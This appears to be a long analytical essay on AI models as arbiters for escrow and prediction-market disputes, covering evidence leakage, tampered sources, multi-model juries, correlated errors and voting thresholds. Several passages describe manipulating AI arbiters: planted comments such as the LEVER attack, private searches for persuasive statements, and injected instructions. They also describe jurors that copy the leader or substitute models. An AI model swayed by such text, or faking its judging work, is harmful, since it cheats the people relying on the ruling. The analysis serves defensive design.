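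The models may also have looked up the answer. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing except the prompt enforced this, and a large disputed market tends to generate articles about how it ended. A search engine's date filter would not have been enough to prevent this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched for information on about 390 forecasting questions with known answers, restricting results to pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) includes a search for "jan 6", restricted to dates before 2020, whose top result was misdated and revealed later events.

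Kota's study also relied on a date filter, and *ForecastGym* (2026) found leaks in the filters of every search provider it tested, including Exa. Leaks matter less here than in a test of forecasting, since an arbiter is supposed to know what happened. But they sometimes let a model in a retrospective test read articles published the following month, which wouldn't be available to an arbiter that has to rule the next morning.

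A model may also remember an outcome from its training. Kota guarded against this by using only markets that closed on or after May 1, 2025, a date meant to fall after the models' training data ended. Chainlink did no such screening, as Kota points out, and chose heavily traded markets, which get unusually thorough news coverage. Most of these markets were probably easy as well. In one recent year, 0.21% of Polymarket's markets went to a UMA vote. At that rate, only three or four of Chainlink's 1,660 would have

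gone to a vote. Large markets probably attract more disputes than that, but Chainlink's 89.3% score still mainly reflects questions that nobody would have brought to an arbiter.

None of the studies included an opponent. The comments in the LEVER attack reversed about a third of Jev's correct decisions. At that rate, an arbiter that is normally right 90% of the time would be right about 60%. Kota names planted sources as an untested risk and notes that all three models would read the same false article. The studies also cover public events, which many people report on. The Lemon complaints are still the closest evidence about the escrow.

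### Mistakes that a proof would confirm

Some of the wrong answers in Kota's study came from missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. Powell did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered "No" because the lists of hosts in the sources left Powell out. Another was whether the S&P 500, an index of US shares, would rise above 6,699.99 between March and the end of 2025. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of any report as a sign that it hadn't happened.

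In another case, the models had the relevant figures and still gave the wrong answer. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that a bill had become law, so all three models answered "No". Kalshi had settled the market as "Yes". The models' answer might be defensible on a strict reading, because they applied a high standard of proof, much as the newer version of Claude did with the Lemon complaints.

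Exact re-execution would have reproduced every one of these rulings, and a zero-knowledge proof would have certified them. Verification can help with such mistakes only indirectly, by establishing a fixed record of what the arbiter read. A trader who had bet on Powell could have used that record to show that the ten sources lacked the relevant information, then produced an eleventh source that contained it. This could change the payment only if the contract allowed an appeal on new evidence.

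### Saving what the arbiter read

An arbiter that searches the live web leaves no such record, and nobody can re-run its ruling on the same input, because web pages change. El Lahib and colleagues found a database of missile tests, first published in 2017, that listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article whose related-stories box mentioned a launch in December 2023. A client who repeated the arbiter's search a week later could get a different ruling even if nobody had cheated.

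The solution is to collect the evidence first and judge it afterwards. Kota's software does this for research purposes. It stores the search query, the time of the search, and each source's title, address, date and key extracts, then gives the same packet to every model. An arbiter would need a stricter version:

1. The contract names the permitted sources, the search query and the time of collection.
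2. At that time, a collector saves the complete pages and the order in which the search engine listed them.
3. The collector gives both parties the files and publishes a commitment to the whole bundle before the arbiter runs.
4. The arbiter reads the bundle and has no other access to the web.
5. Anyone who doubts the ruling runs the arbiter again on the saved files.

The bundle should include the order of the search results because that changes too. El Lahib and colleagues describe an earlier forecasting test that used saved copies of old pages but ranked them with the current version of Google, so later events could affect which pages a model saw first.

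Extracts are a risky substitute for complete pages. Another of Kota's questions was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. It did, but two models found no mention of it in the sources, possibly because they had only parts of the pages. The third treated the question as being about a performer called Star. But complete pages make a proof harder to produce. Ten 1,000-word articles come to nearly 14,000 tokens, close to the longest text that Sable has proved and about 13 times FlashProve's limit.

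Whoever collects the evidence can influence the ruling. A dishonest collector could repeat the search until the results favoured the contractor, or leave out a page that hurt the contractor's case. A web-session proof can show that a saved page came from a newspaper's server, but not that the collector saved every page it should have. If several unconnected people each collected a bundle of evidence and committed to it separately, the parties could compare the bundles and notice a gap.

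### False material in a genuine bundle

A commitment also doesn't show whether the pages were true when the collector saved them. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, notes that cryptographic proofs of delivery in general can show that data arrived unaltered, but not that the data were correct. Caldarelli therefore calls the oracle problem more a problem of knowledge than a technical one, and argues that AI can filter doubtful inputs but can't remove the need to trust somebody's account of the world.

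In November 2025 traders had $1.3 million in a Polymarket contract on whether Russian forces would take Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. The contract settled according to an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Somebody changed the map to show Russian control of a key intersection, the market paid out, and the change then disappeared. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that nothing else pointed to such an advance and that some traders stood to make as much as 33,000%. ISW called the edit unauthorised and apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). It later removed a researcher's name from its website but has not publicly said who made the edit or why.

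If an arbiter had read a perfect copy of the map during those hours, it would have ruled "Yes", and every re-run would have produced the same ruling. Better rules might have prevented this. The data site Struct reproduces the rules of a similar market that ran until November 21. Those rules count the intersection as captured if any part of it is shaded red, but exclude "temporary glitches or errors". An arbiter could apply that exclusion only if it knew about the error, and the institute didn't disown the edit until November 17. The rules also allow a rival map only when the institute's map is unavailable, so a contradiction between the two wouldn't count. Requiring both maps to agree would have been safer. Waiting for the notice that the day's changes are final would also have been safer, but the institute introduced it only after the incident.

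404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false advance just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, while the institute dates the edit to the following night in US Eastern time. The two accounts are about half a day apart. A series of time-stamped copies of the map would at least have established the sequence of events.

The Paris temperature markets of April 2026 are a harder case, because the suspect numbers came from the official instrument. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports sudden temperature jumps at Charles de Gaulle airport on the evenings of April 6 and April 15. On April 15 the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes and the humidity fell sharply. The two markets drew about $1.4 million in bets. France's weather agency filed a complaint about tampering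 with its equipment, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

If somebody did heat the sensor, a digital signature from the weather station would have been valid even though the temperature was false. A meteorologist whose firm certifies weather insurance at the airport recognised that the pattern was physically odd and was one of the people who reported it. An arbiter could also catch such an anomaly if its bundle included the humidity and the readings from nearby stations, and if its rules let it reject an implausible number. Polymarket responded by switching to Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but someone could tamper with the sensor there too.

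People can also put pressure on a source after an event. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a correspondent for the *Times of Israel*, wrote a short post about an Iranian missile that had hit open ground near Jerusalem. The post became evidence in a dispute over a Polymarket bet. Fabian's *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* describes death threats from bettors who wanted the story rewritten. Five days after the post, one message gave Fabian 90 minutes "to update the lie" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Fabian had given in, a bundle collected that evening would have contained a false report on an authentic page from a respectable newspaper.

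A bundle saved on the day of the strike would have made the threats pointless. But the map case needed a later copy, because an early one would have preserved the false edit and missed the correction. No single collection time protects against both problems. The parties could save copies at several points and agree in advance that any difference between the copies delays payment until somebody explains it. Verification can prevent people from rewriting evidence later, but it can do little about evidence that was false from the start.

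### Questions with no agreed answer

Sometimes the facts are clear but the contract's rule gives a different answer. Hall's essay for a16z crypto describes a market on when the US government shutdown of 2025 would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the contract went by the website of a government personnel office, which didn't show the change until November 13. Traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. An arbiter that followed the contract exactly would have paid traders who were wrong about the event, and it's doubtful whether that should count as an error.

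The rule in the Venezuelan election market supported either answer, and photographs of Zelensky's outfit didn't settle what counts as a suit. Similarly, the client and the contractor may agree that the program fails on malformed files but disagree about whether it still works "reliably", so more evidence wouldn't necessarily help.

Gensyn recommends wording contracts more precisely to reduce ambiguity, which would have helped in the shutdown market but may not prevent many other disputes. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which traders had later disputed, and asked them to predict which ones. The best model was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o 40%, while guessing would have given 50%. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mostly from later events that the rule writers didn't foresee. That is plausible, but the models may have missed flaws that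 a good contract lawyer would have caught.

An arbiter could also be allowed to say that a question has no answer. The models in Kota's study had to choose "Yes" or "No" even when their sources were useless, and Kota suggests adding the option to abstain. Models may use this option too rarely unless prompted to. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, the expert would have cancelled three of the 100 questions checked, but the system cancelled only one of those three. On their own, the Gemini agents would have cancelled none of the 1,499 questions, partly because they accepted search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

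Repeating the ruling doesn't reliably expose ambiguity either. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the disputed markets, presumably including many that reasonable people had argued over for days. Gensyn leaves open what an arbiter should aim for in such cases and whose judgement should define that aim.

Verification can't make a ruling on "reliably" correct if no correct answer exists. It can show that the client and the contractor got the procedure they agreed to, and that nobody chose the model or the prompt after seeing who would benefit. Many people would accept a loss on those terms, as they accept a fair coin toss. Unlike a coin toss, however, the ruling can change with the wording of a party's statement. The contractor can try out statements in private until one wins, and this takes the fewest trials when the arbiter could reasonably rule either way.

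## Juries made of several different models

A jury of different models might make a winning statement harder to find, because the contractor would have to persuade most of the jurors instead of a single arbiter. It might also outvote one model's odd reading of "reliably". Both benefits depend on the models failing in different disputes, but studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models often fail on the same questions.

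### How GenLayer runs a jury

GenLayer is building a blockchain on which AI models vote on questions that need judgement. The jurors are validators, people or companies that lock up tokens, run the network's software and connect it to language models of their choice. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* and the project's later documentation describe a process that would work like this in the escrow:

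1. One party submits the dispute. The network then draws five validators at random, using a function whose result outsiders can't predict but can check afterwards.
2. One of the five becomes the leader. The leader's model reads the evidence and proposes a ruling with reasons.
3. The other four run their own models on the same task, compare their results with the leader's and submit sealed votes to accept or reject it.
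4. The validators reveal their votes. If a majority accepts, the ruling stands for now. If not, another validator becomes leader and the process starts again. If the jurors never agree, the money stays where it is.
5. Anyone who dislikes the ruling can post a bond and appeal before a deadline. If nobody does, the ruling becomes final and the smart contract pays out.

Two models will almost never write identical reasons, so the jurors need a test of whether two rulings are equivalent. Whoever writes the smart contract chooses this test. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* recommends comparing only the parts that matter, such as the winner's name, and allowing small differences in numbers. A juror can also ask a model whether two answers agree.

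A jury of several models serves little purpose if the jurors test the leader's answer carelessly. GenLayer warns developers against having jurors check only the answer's format, since a false ruling can be correctly formatted. Developers can also save money by switching the comparison off and trusting the leader. A ruling from a "five-model jury" may therefore come from one model, so the client and the contractor should read the test before they sign.

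According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first decide whether to reopen an appealed case. If they do, a new leader proposes a ruling, and all the old and new jurors vote on it. The jury roughly doubles in each round and can grow to 1,000 members. Appellants who turn out to be right earn a reward, and the others may lose their bond.

Jurors earn a reward for voting with the majority and pay a penalty for voting against it, much as in UMA and Kleros. GenLayer was still finishing this part of the system in January 2026. It lists only missed deadlines as grounds for a validator to lose staked tokens, not running the wrong model.

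GenLayer advertised in 2025 that its juries would settle cases in under an hour, typically for less than a dollar, but its later plans imply a higher price. GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* (2026) estimates that validators must be paid 60 to 100 times the cost of running the model, or they will be tempted to skip the work. If a run costs one cent and every juror is paid that multiple, a jury of five costs $3 to $5 and an appeal to 1,000 jurors costs $600 to $1,000. Such an appeal would be acceptable for the escrow but far too expensive for a $60 complaint.

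In July 2026 a consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). Internet Court is an open standard that combines payment, escrow and dispute resolution for AI agents trading on behalf of people or businesses. GenLayer's *The Adjudication Layer for the Agentic Economy* says that GenLayer "is not a court" and that its rulings are not automatically legally binding. Around the start of 2026, GenLayer planned to run two more test networks and a final round of security audits before opening its main network. It is unclear whether the main network has since opened, or how much money Internet Court has handled.

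### What the jury theorem requires

GenLayer justifies its design with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) states the modern version: if advisers are independent and each is right more often than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. "Independent" means that when one juror gets a dispute wrong, another is no more likely to get it wrong too.

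Take five independent jurors who each get one dispute in ten wrong. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This is a large improvement on 10%, and 11 such jurors would be wrong only 0.03% of the time. But suppose that in half of all disputes the jurors either all err or all get it right, because they share a blind spot. In those disputes the jury is no better than a single juror, so its overall error rate is

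½ × 10% + ½ × 0.9% ≈ 5.4%

A jury of 11 would still be wrong 5.0% of the time, and no number of jurors could bring the figure below that.

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), a post defending GenLayer's design, argues that jurors can be independent even if they all run the same model. It compares them to repeated rolls of one die: the die may be biased, but each roll is a separate event as long as each juror uses a different random seed. The runs are independent within one dispute, but that doesn't protect the client. If the model favours the contractor's reading of "reliably" 95% of the time on this evidence, five runs with different seeds will produce a majority for the contractor 99.9% of the time, and adding jurors would make the same mistake even more likely. The post accepts that the system converges on the majority view of its validators, which may not be the truth.

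The post also calculates how many dishonest jurors a large jury can tolerate. If a share *m* of the jurors always votes for the wrong side and honest jurors are right with probability *p*, the right side wins when *p*(1 − *m*) is more than one-half. In an easy dispute, where *p* is 90%, the jury can tolerate up to about 44% dishonest members. In a close dispute, where *p* is 60%, the limit falls to about 17%.

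### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models as jurors could therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

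To measure what this does to a jury, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the jury was worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of jurors and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the jurors always err on the same questions. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine jurors were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. The jury was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the jury by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

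This comparison slightly understates the value of juries, because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best. The nine models averaged about 67.5%, so the jury gave some protection against choosing a bad one. The questions were also unusually hard, and at least 80% of people agreed on the answer to fewer than one in five. This makes them resemble disputes, but it also means some of the models' "errors" are debatable. On the questions where people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have been worth four to six.

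The same formula suggests that adding many jurors on appeal helps little. At a correlation of 0.39, five jurors are worth 1.95 independent votes and 1,000 are worth 2.55, so the contractor could pay for 995 extra jurors and gain only about 0.6 of an independent vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also proves that, if correlation persists, random variation in the share of correct votes never shrinks to zero, however many models vote.

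More recent experiments have found even closer agreement on errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If three voters are independent and equally accurate, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which would have been 64.9% here. The majority was actually right 59.9% of the time, because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Trading is probably an extreme case, since the models mostly made the same call, but the legal questions are close to an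 arbiter's work.

Shared errors also make a unanimous ruling less reliable. If five jurors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, about one in 59,000 of their unanimous rulings will be wrong. If they share their errors in half of all disputes, as in the earlier example, about 6% will be wrong. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the questions where they all agreed.

A split vote is a useful warning, but it doesn't mean the jury has failed. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a panel of 20 independent advisers, each 90% accurate, has at least two members on each side 61% of the time, even though its majority is almost always right. However, the majority in a 3–2 vote among five such advisers is right only 90% of the time, the same as one adviser alone. In Kohli's main test, the jurors disagreed on about nine-tenths of the questions the jury got wrong. Sending every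 split ruling to a person would have caught most errors, but that person would have had to review 68% of the questions.

### When a jury helps the attacker

GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* argues that fooling three models out of five is less likely than fooling a single one. This is true only if the attack works on each model less than half the time. If it works more than half the time, a majority vote makes the attack more likely to succeed, just as it makes a correct verdict more likely when each juror is right more than half the time.

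| Chance of fooling one juror | Majority of 5 independent jurors | Majority of 11 independent jurors | Any jury whose members all react alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 40% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 60% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 80% |

If the contractor's statement fools each model 60% of the time, the client's appeal to a larger jury makes the contractor more likely to win. Real attacks have success rates both above and below 50%. LEVER, an attack that adds comments containing no new facts, worked 35% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. At those rates, an attack would fool a majority of five independent jurors between 23% and 80% of the time. However, LEVER tailored its comments to each model, and a single statement used on all of them would probably do worse.

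A contractor with private copies of five models can search for a statement that persuades a majority of them by keeping each change that raises the average chance of winning. If each model costs one cent per trial, 100,000 trials would cost $5,000 with five models instead of $1,000 with one. The search would also need more trials, because fewer statements would work on a majority. A jury makes an attack more expensive, but perhaps not enough to protect $50,000. If some jurors run closed models, the contractor can query those models or rely on attacks that transfer from similar ones.

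The contractor can also ignore the strongest jurors. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to break four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted every attack tried. If jurors varied as much in how hard they are to manipulate, the contractor could concentrate on the three weakest, though breaking safeguards isn't the same as winning a dispute.

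### Drawing the jurors late

GenLayer draws its jurors only after somebody submits the dispute. If the contractor can no longer change the statement by then, they cannot tailor it to the models chosen. This is an advantage over Hall's scheme, in which everyone knows the one model from the start. The smart contract would have to fix both statements before the draw and refuse a second submission, or the contractor could keep trying for a favourable jury.

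Selecting jurors late hides who will serve, but an attacker can still guess which models they are likely to run. GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration* recommends particular models to validators and supplies ready-made settings. Suppose a statement always fools one popular model and no others. If 60% of validators run that model, a random jury of five will have a fooled majority 68% of the time. If only 20% run it, the figure is 6%. Random selection therefore protects against such a statement only if the validators as a whole run a variety of models.

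### Rewording and filtering the evidence

GenLayer's other defence is "greyboxing", in which each validator processes the input in its own way before passing it to a model. In 2024 GenLayer described paraphrasing the text, splitting its words into different tokens and rejecting passages to which a language model assigns a low probability. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* also proposes randomly changing the prompt's structure and the model's settings for each dispute. The paper argues that preparing a guaranteed universal attack then "becomes impossible", but reports no test of this.

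The text filters in GenLayer's current software do less. They standardise unusual characters, tidy up spaces and remove invisible characters. This should stop an instruction hidden in invisible text, but not an ordinary paragraph arguing that "reliably" means "on properly formed files". Validators can write stronger filters, though these may also damage honest evidence. If a filter paraphrases "reliably" as "usually", it could decide the escrow before any juror has considered it. The earlier tests on judges showed that splitting words into unusual pieces carries a similar risk.

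Rewording the instructions does little about errors that the models share. Kohli tried a differently worded prompt, a different order of answers and a higher temperature, and the nine models remained worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. These results concern ordinary mistakes, so varied prompts might still disrupt a carefully tuned attack. But a contractor could prepare for the variation by testing each statement under many prompts, just as they could test it with many random seeds.

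*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from a related task, in which models summarise many people's opinions as a statement of consensus. The defence combined a program that looks for injected instructions, a structured format for the opinions and further training, and it substantially reduced the cases in which an attack turned the consensus the wrong way. According to the study, better detectors may also lead to more sophisticated attacks. GenLayer advises developers to keep users' free text out of the prompt wherever possible, which is sensible but hard to do when the dispute consists largely of what two people have written.

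### How the rewards discourage independent jurors

Paying jurors to agree with the majority gives them a reason to run the same model as everyone else. Suppose four jurors use the same popular model and always agree, while the fifth uses an equally accurate model with unrelated errors. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, the fifth juror will disagree with the others in 18% of disputes (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and pay a penalty each time, despite being right in half of those disputes. GenLayer has suggested that its foundation could reward jurors for using the least-used models, which would help if the bonus exceeded the expected penalties and there were a way to verify which jurors were running those models.

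A juror can save even more by running no model at all and accepting whatever the leader proposes. Sealed votes stop jurors from copying one another, but a juror can do this without knowing anyone's vote.

GenLayer expects high pay to make it pointless for jurors to copy the leader's ruling without doing the work, but higher pay could make copying more attractive. If five independent jurors are each right 90% of the time and the leader's vote counts towards the majority, a juror who does the work ends up in the majority 90.2% of the time. One who always copies the leader does so 92.6% of the time, because the copier and the leader already hold two of the five votes.

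Honest jurors fare better against copiers if appeals correct every mistake and jurors are paid only for being right in the end. A copier and an equally accurate honest juror would both succeed 90% of the time, though the copier would still save the cost of running a model. Ignoring penalties, if pay is 60 times that cost, running a model is worthwhile only if it raises the juror's chance of success by more than 1.7 percentage points. A juror whose model is clearly better than the average leader's would gain that much, but many others would not. GenLayer planned to test its estimate on the Bradbury network and adjust the pay.

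### What anyone can check about a juror

GenLayer treats the secrecy of each validator's setup as a protection, because an attacker who doesn't know which model will read a statement has no single model to target. But it also prevents the client from checking the jury. Buterin's choice between an arbiter that nobody can verify and one that an attacker can copy therefore applies to each juror.

Each validator's operator chooses the models, and the default software tries the available ones in no fixed order, moving to another if a provider is overloaded. GenLayer has said that it needs a way for validators to report which model they used in each case. These reports would help measure variety, but a juror could name an expensive model and run a cheap one. Such a substitution would be hard to detect because the tests for it need many answers and a juror casts one vote per dispute. GenLayer has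 also announced a partnership with LibertAI, a decentralised AI platform, to give validators access to models with remote attestation. If jurors had to use attested models, the parties could check which model each juror ran, but they would have to trust the chip maker instead of the juror.

Copying is harder to detect, because a juror who copies the leader without looking at the evidence casts the same vote as an honest juror who agrees with the leader. GenLayer stores the leader's result but doesn't automatically store the other jurors' answers. A long record could still expose a juror who always copies. If an honest juror has a 10% chance of accepting a bad ruling, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of accepting five in a row that the majority rejected. A copier could avoid suspicion by occasionally rejecting a ruling.

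Several jurors may also depend on one provider without anybody noticing. GenLayer lists companies that offer validators free credits, and one OpenRouter account gives access to many models. If one gateway served 30% of validators, it would handle a majority of the votes in about 16% of five-member juries. Someone who broke into it could decide those disputes, whatever models the jurors had chosen. Different brand names don't guarantee different models either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

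As a compromise, each juror could publish a commitment to its model, prompt, filters and provider before the draw, then reveal them after the vote but before the appeal deadline. If the model had public weights and the juror also revealed the seed, the client could re-run that vote and show that the juror had copied the leader or used a different setup. For a closed model, the client would see only the name that the juror had committed to. Future attackers would also learn from each disclosure what jurors tend to run, so validators would have to keep changing their setups. The parties could then no longer test in advance the jury that would decide their case.

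## Bonds, voting thresholds and human review

If most models in an AI jury misread "reliably" in the same way, adding more won't help. Some designers therefore accept that an AI arbiter will sometimes be wrong and try to limit the damage from its errors, mostly by giving people the power to reverse or punish them.

### Making a ruling hard to overturn

Gensyn proposes a system in which an AI model gives the first answer and token holders can vote to overturn it. Overturning takes a share α of the votes, where α is more than one-half. Suppose the model is wrong with probability ε, an attacker controls some of the votes, and everyone else votes for the truth. The attacker wants the wrong answer to stand, and what that takes depends on the model's answer:

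- If the model is right (probability 1 − ε), the attacker has to overturn it, which takes a share α of the votes.
- If the model is wrong (probability ε), the attacker only has to stop the honest voters from reaching α, which takes slightly more than 1 − α.

Gensyn scores the ease of each attack as one minus the share of votes it requires. Overturning a right answer therefore scores 1 − α, and blocking a correction scores α. Each score is multiplied by the probability that the attacker faces that situation, and the larger result is the system's vulnerability:

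vulnerability = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

As α rises, the first term falls and the second grows, so the maximum is lowest where they are equal:

(1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα, so 1 − ε − α = 0, and α = 1 − ε

At that threshold the vulnerability is ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 4.75%. The best model that Wen and colleagues tested on disputed Polymarket markets disagreed with UMA's result 10.42% of the time. If that were its true error rate, the best threshold would be 89.58% and the vulnerability about 9.3%. This is only an illustration, because UMA's results may be wrong.

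The calculation treats ε as fixed, which requires what Gensyn calls credible neutrality: the answer may depend on the truth and the state of the world, but never on who has bet how much on what. If traders' positions can influence the answer, the designer has to allow for any error rate from 0 to 1. The formula gives 1 − α at an error rate of 0 and α at an error rate of 1. The worst case is therefore the larger of α and 1 − α, which is never below one-half and equals one-half only when α does. Gensyn concludes that UMA, whose proposers can see the bets before they answer, can't do better than a simple majority. (The formula doesn't cover UMA's current 65% rule, which applies to both answers.)

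A reporter can have low vulnerability and still give bad answers. Gensyn's example of a neutral but useless reporter is a potato. A coin toss is equally neutral. With ε at one-half, its vulnerability is 25%, compared with 50% at best for a system that traders can influence, but honest voters would have to correct half of its answers.

### Which attackers a 95% threshold stops

The table shows how often an attacker could force a wrong result if the model is wrong 5% of the time and all other voters are honest. The 4.75% is not the probability that an attack succeeds, because that depends on how many votes the attacker has.

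| Attacker's share of the votes | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Never | Never |
| 20% | Never | 5% of disputes |
| 45% | Never | 5% of disputes |
| 60% | Always | 5% of disputes |
| 97% | Always | Always |

The higher threshold protects much better against an attacker with 60% of the votes, but worse against one with 20%, who could do nothing under a simple majority, because anyone with just over 5% can keep a wrong ruling in place. The holders of the nine wallets with nearly half of UMA's voting power would therefore gain from the change if they voted together and everyone else were honest. The high threshold looks better if other voters follow a large holder to avoid a penalty, as some may have done in the vote on the Ukraine minerals deal, because the holder would need nearly everyone to follow.

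A 95% threshold also requires honest voters to agree almost unanimously, which is unlikely when the question is whether a program works "reliably". Gensyn counts only the votes cast. If it counted all staked tokens, as UMA does, UMA's average turnout of 92% would be too low to overturn a ruling even if every voter agreed.

### When a party can influence the ruling

Gensyn argues that fixing a model's weights and prompt before a market opens makes the model approximately neutral. This stops traders from changing the model, but they may still be able to change what it reads, as the contractor can in the $50,000 escrow. If the contractor finds a statement that is certain to fool the arbiter, ε becomes 1 for that dispute, and the vulnerability at a 95% threshold rises from 4.75% to 95%. The contractor would need only slightly more than 5% of the votes to keep the money.

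An attack that works only some of the time can also do a lot of damage. The LEVER attack, for example, reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions. At that rate, an arbiter that is normally wrong 5% of the time would be wrong about 38% of the time, and its vulnerability at the 95% threshold would be about 36%. A designer who knew this would choose a threshold of 62%, which would reduce the vulnerability to about 24%. The theorem therefore depends on the arbiter's error rate under attack, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure. Gensyn lists resistance to corrupted sources as a separate requirement and leaves its full treatment for later work. For now, a very high threshold is much better suited to sports results from several independent sources than to the escrow.

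Gensyn's own prediction market, Delphi, doesn't appear to use the threshold. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes a choice between fast commercial models and slower open-weight ones whose answers anyone can re-run, but it describes no vote that could overturn a model's answer. A market's creator picks the model, writes the prompt from a template and keeps a position in the market. The creator could word the prompt to favour their own side, and a re-run would only confirm the result.

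### Errors that an attacker can predict

Gensyn refines the formula for questions with several possible answers. An attacker who has bet on one particular wrong answer gains nothing when the model gives a different wrong answer. Let ε* be the probability of the wrong answers that a single attacker could profit from. The second term of the formula becomes ε*α, and setting the two terms equal gives

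α = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*)

with a vulnerability of ε*(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*). Suppose a question has five possible answers and the model is wrong 10% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the four wrong answers. Then ε* is 2.5%, and the vulnerability is about 2.4%, compared with 9% on a yes-or-no question. The escrow gets no such benefit if the arbiter can only choose between the client and the contractor. Nor does it help against someone who happens to hold a position that pays off whenever the model errs, because for that person ε* equals ε.

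Gensyn warns that language models' mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Models tend to side with whichever account sounds more confident, and they do worse in some subjects and languages. An attacker can learn these patterns and bet accordingly. In Kota's study, for example, a panel of models was right on 83% of all questions but only 58% of those about companies. Setting the threshold at the 83% average would leave the company questions with a vulnerability of about 35%. A separate threshold of 58% for them would reduce it to 24%.

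The threshold could also vary with the model's confidence. If the model outputs a 2% chance of being wrong, overturning it would take 98% of the votes. This works only if traders cannot influence the number and the model is calibrated, meaning that it is wrong in 2% of the cases where it outputs 2%. The contractor could exploit the rule by searching for a statement that makes the model give a wrong answer with 99% confidence. The threshold would then rise to 99%, so the contractor would need only about 1% of the votes to block a correction.

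### Letting models compete and people check a sample

Buterin prefers a design in which no single model makes the final decision. In September 2025 he wrote on X that using one AI to allocate funding was a bad idea, because people would put instructions to send them the money anywhere the model might read. He favoured an open market of models in which anyone could trigger a check by a human jury. The idea belongs to what he calls "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him defining this as starting from a fact one wants to know and then designing a market to get it from the participants.

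Applied to disputes, the scheme could work like this:

1. Anyone can enter a model, with a bond, and submit its rulings on a large set of disputes.
2. After the rulings are in, the system draws some disputes at random and sends them to a human jury.
3. Models that match the jury earn money, and those that don't lose part of their bonds.
4. The best models, or a weighted combination of them, decide the remaining disputes.

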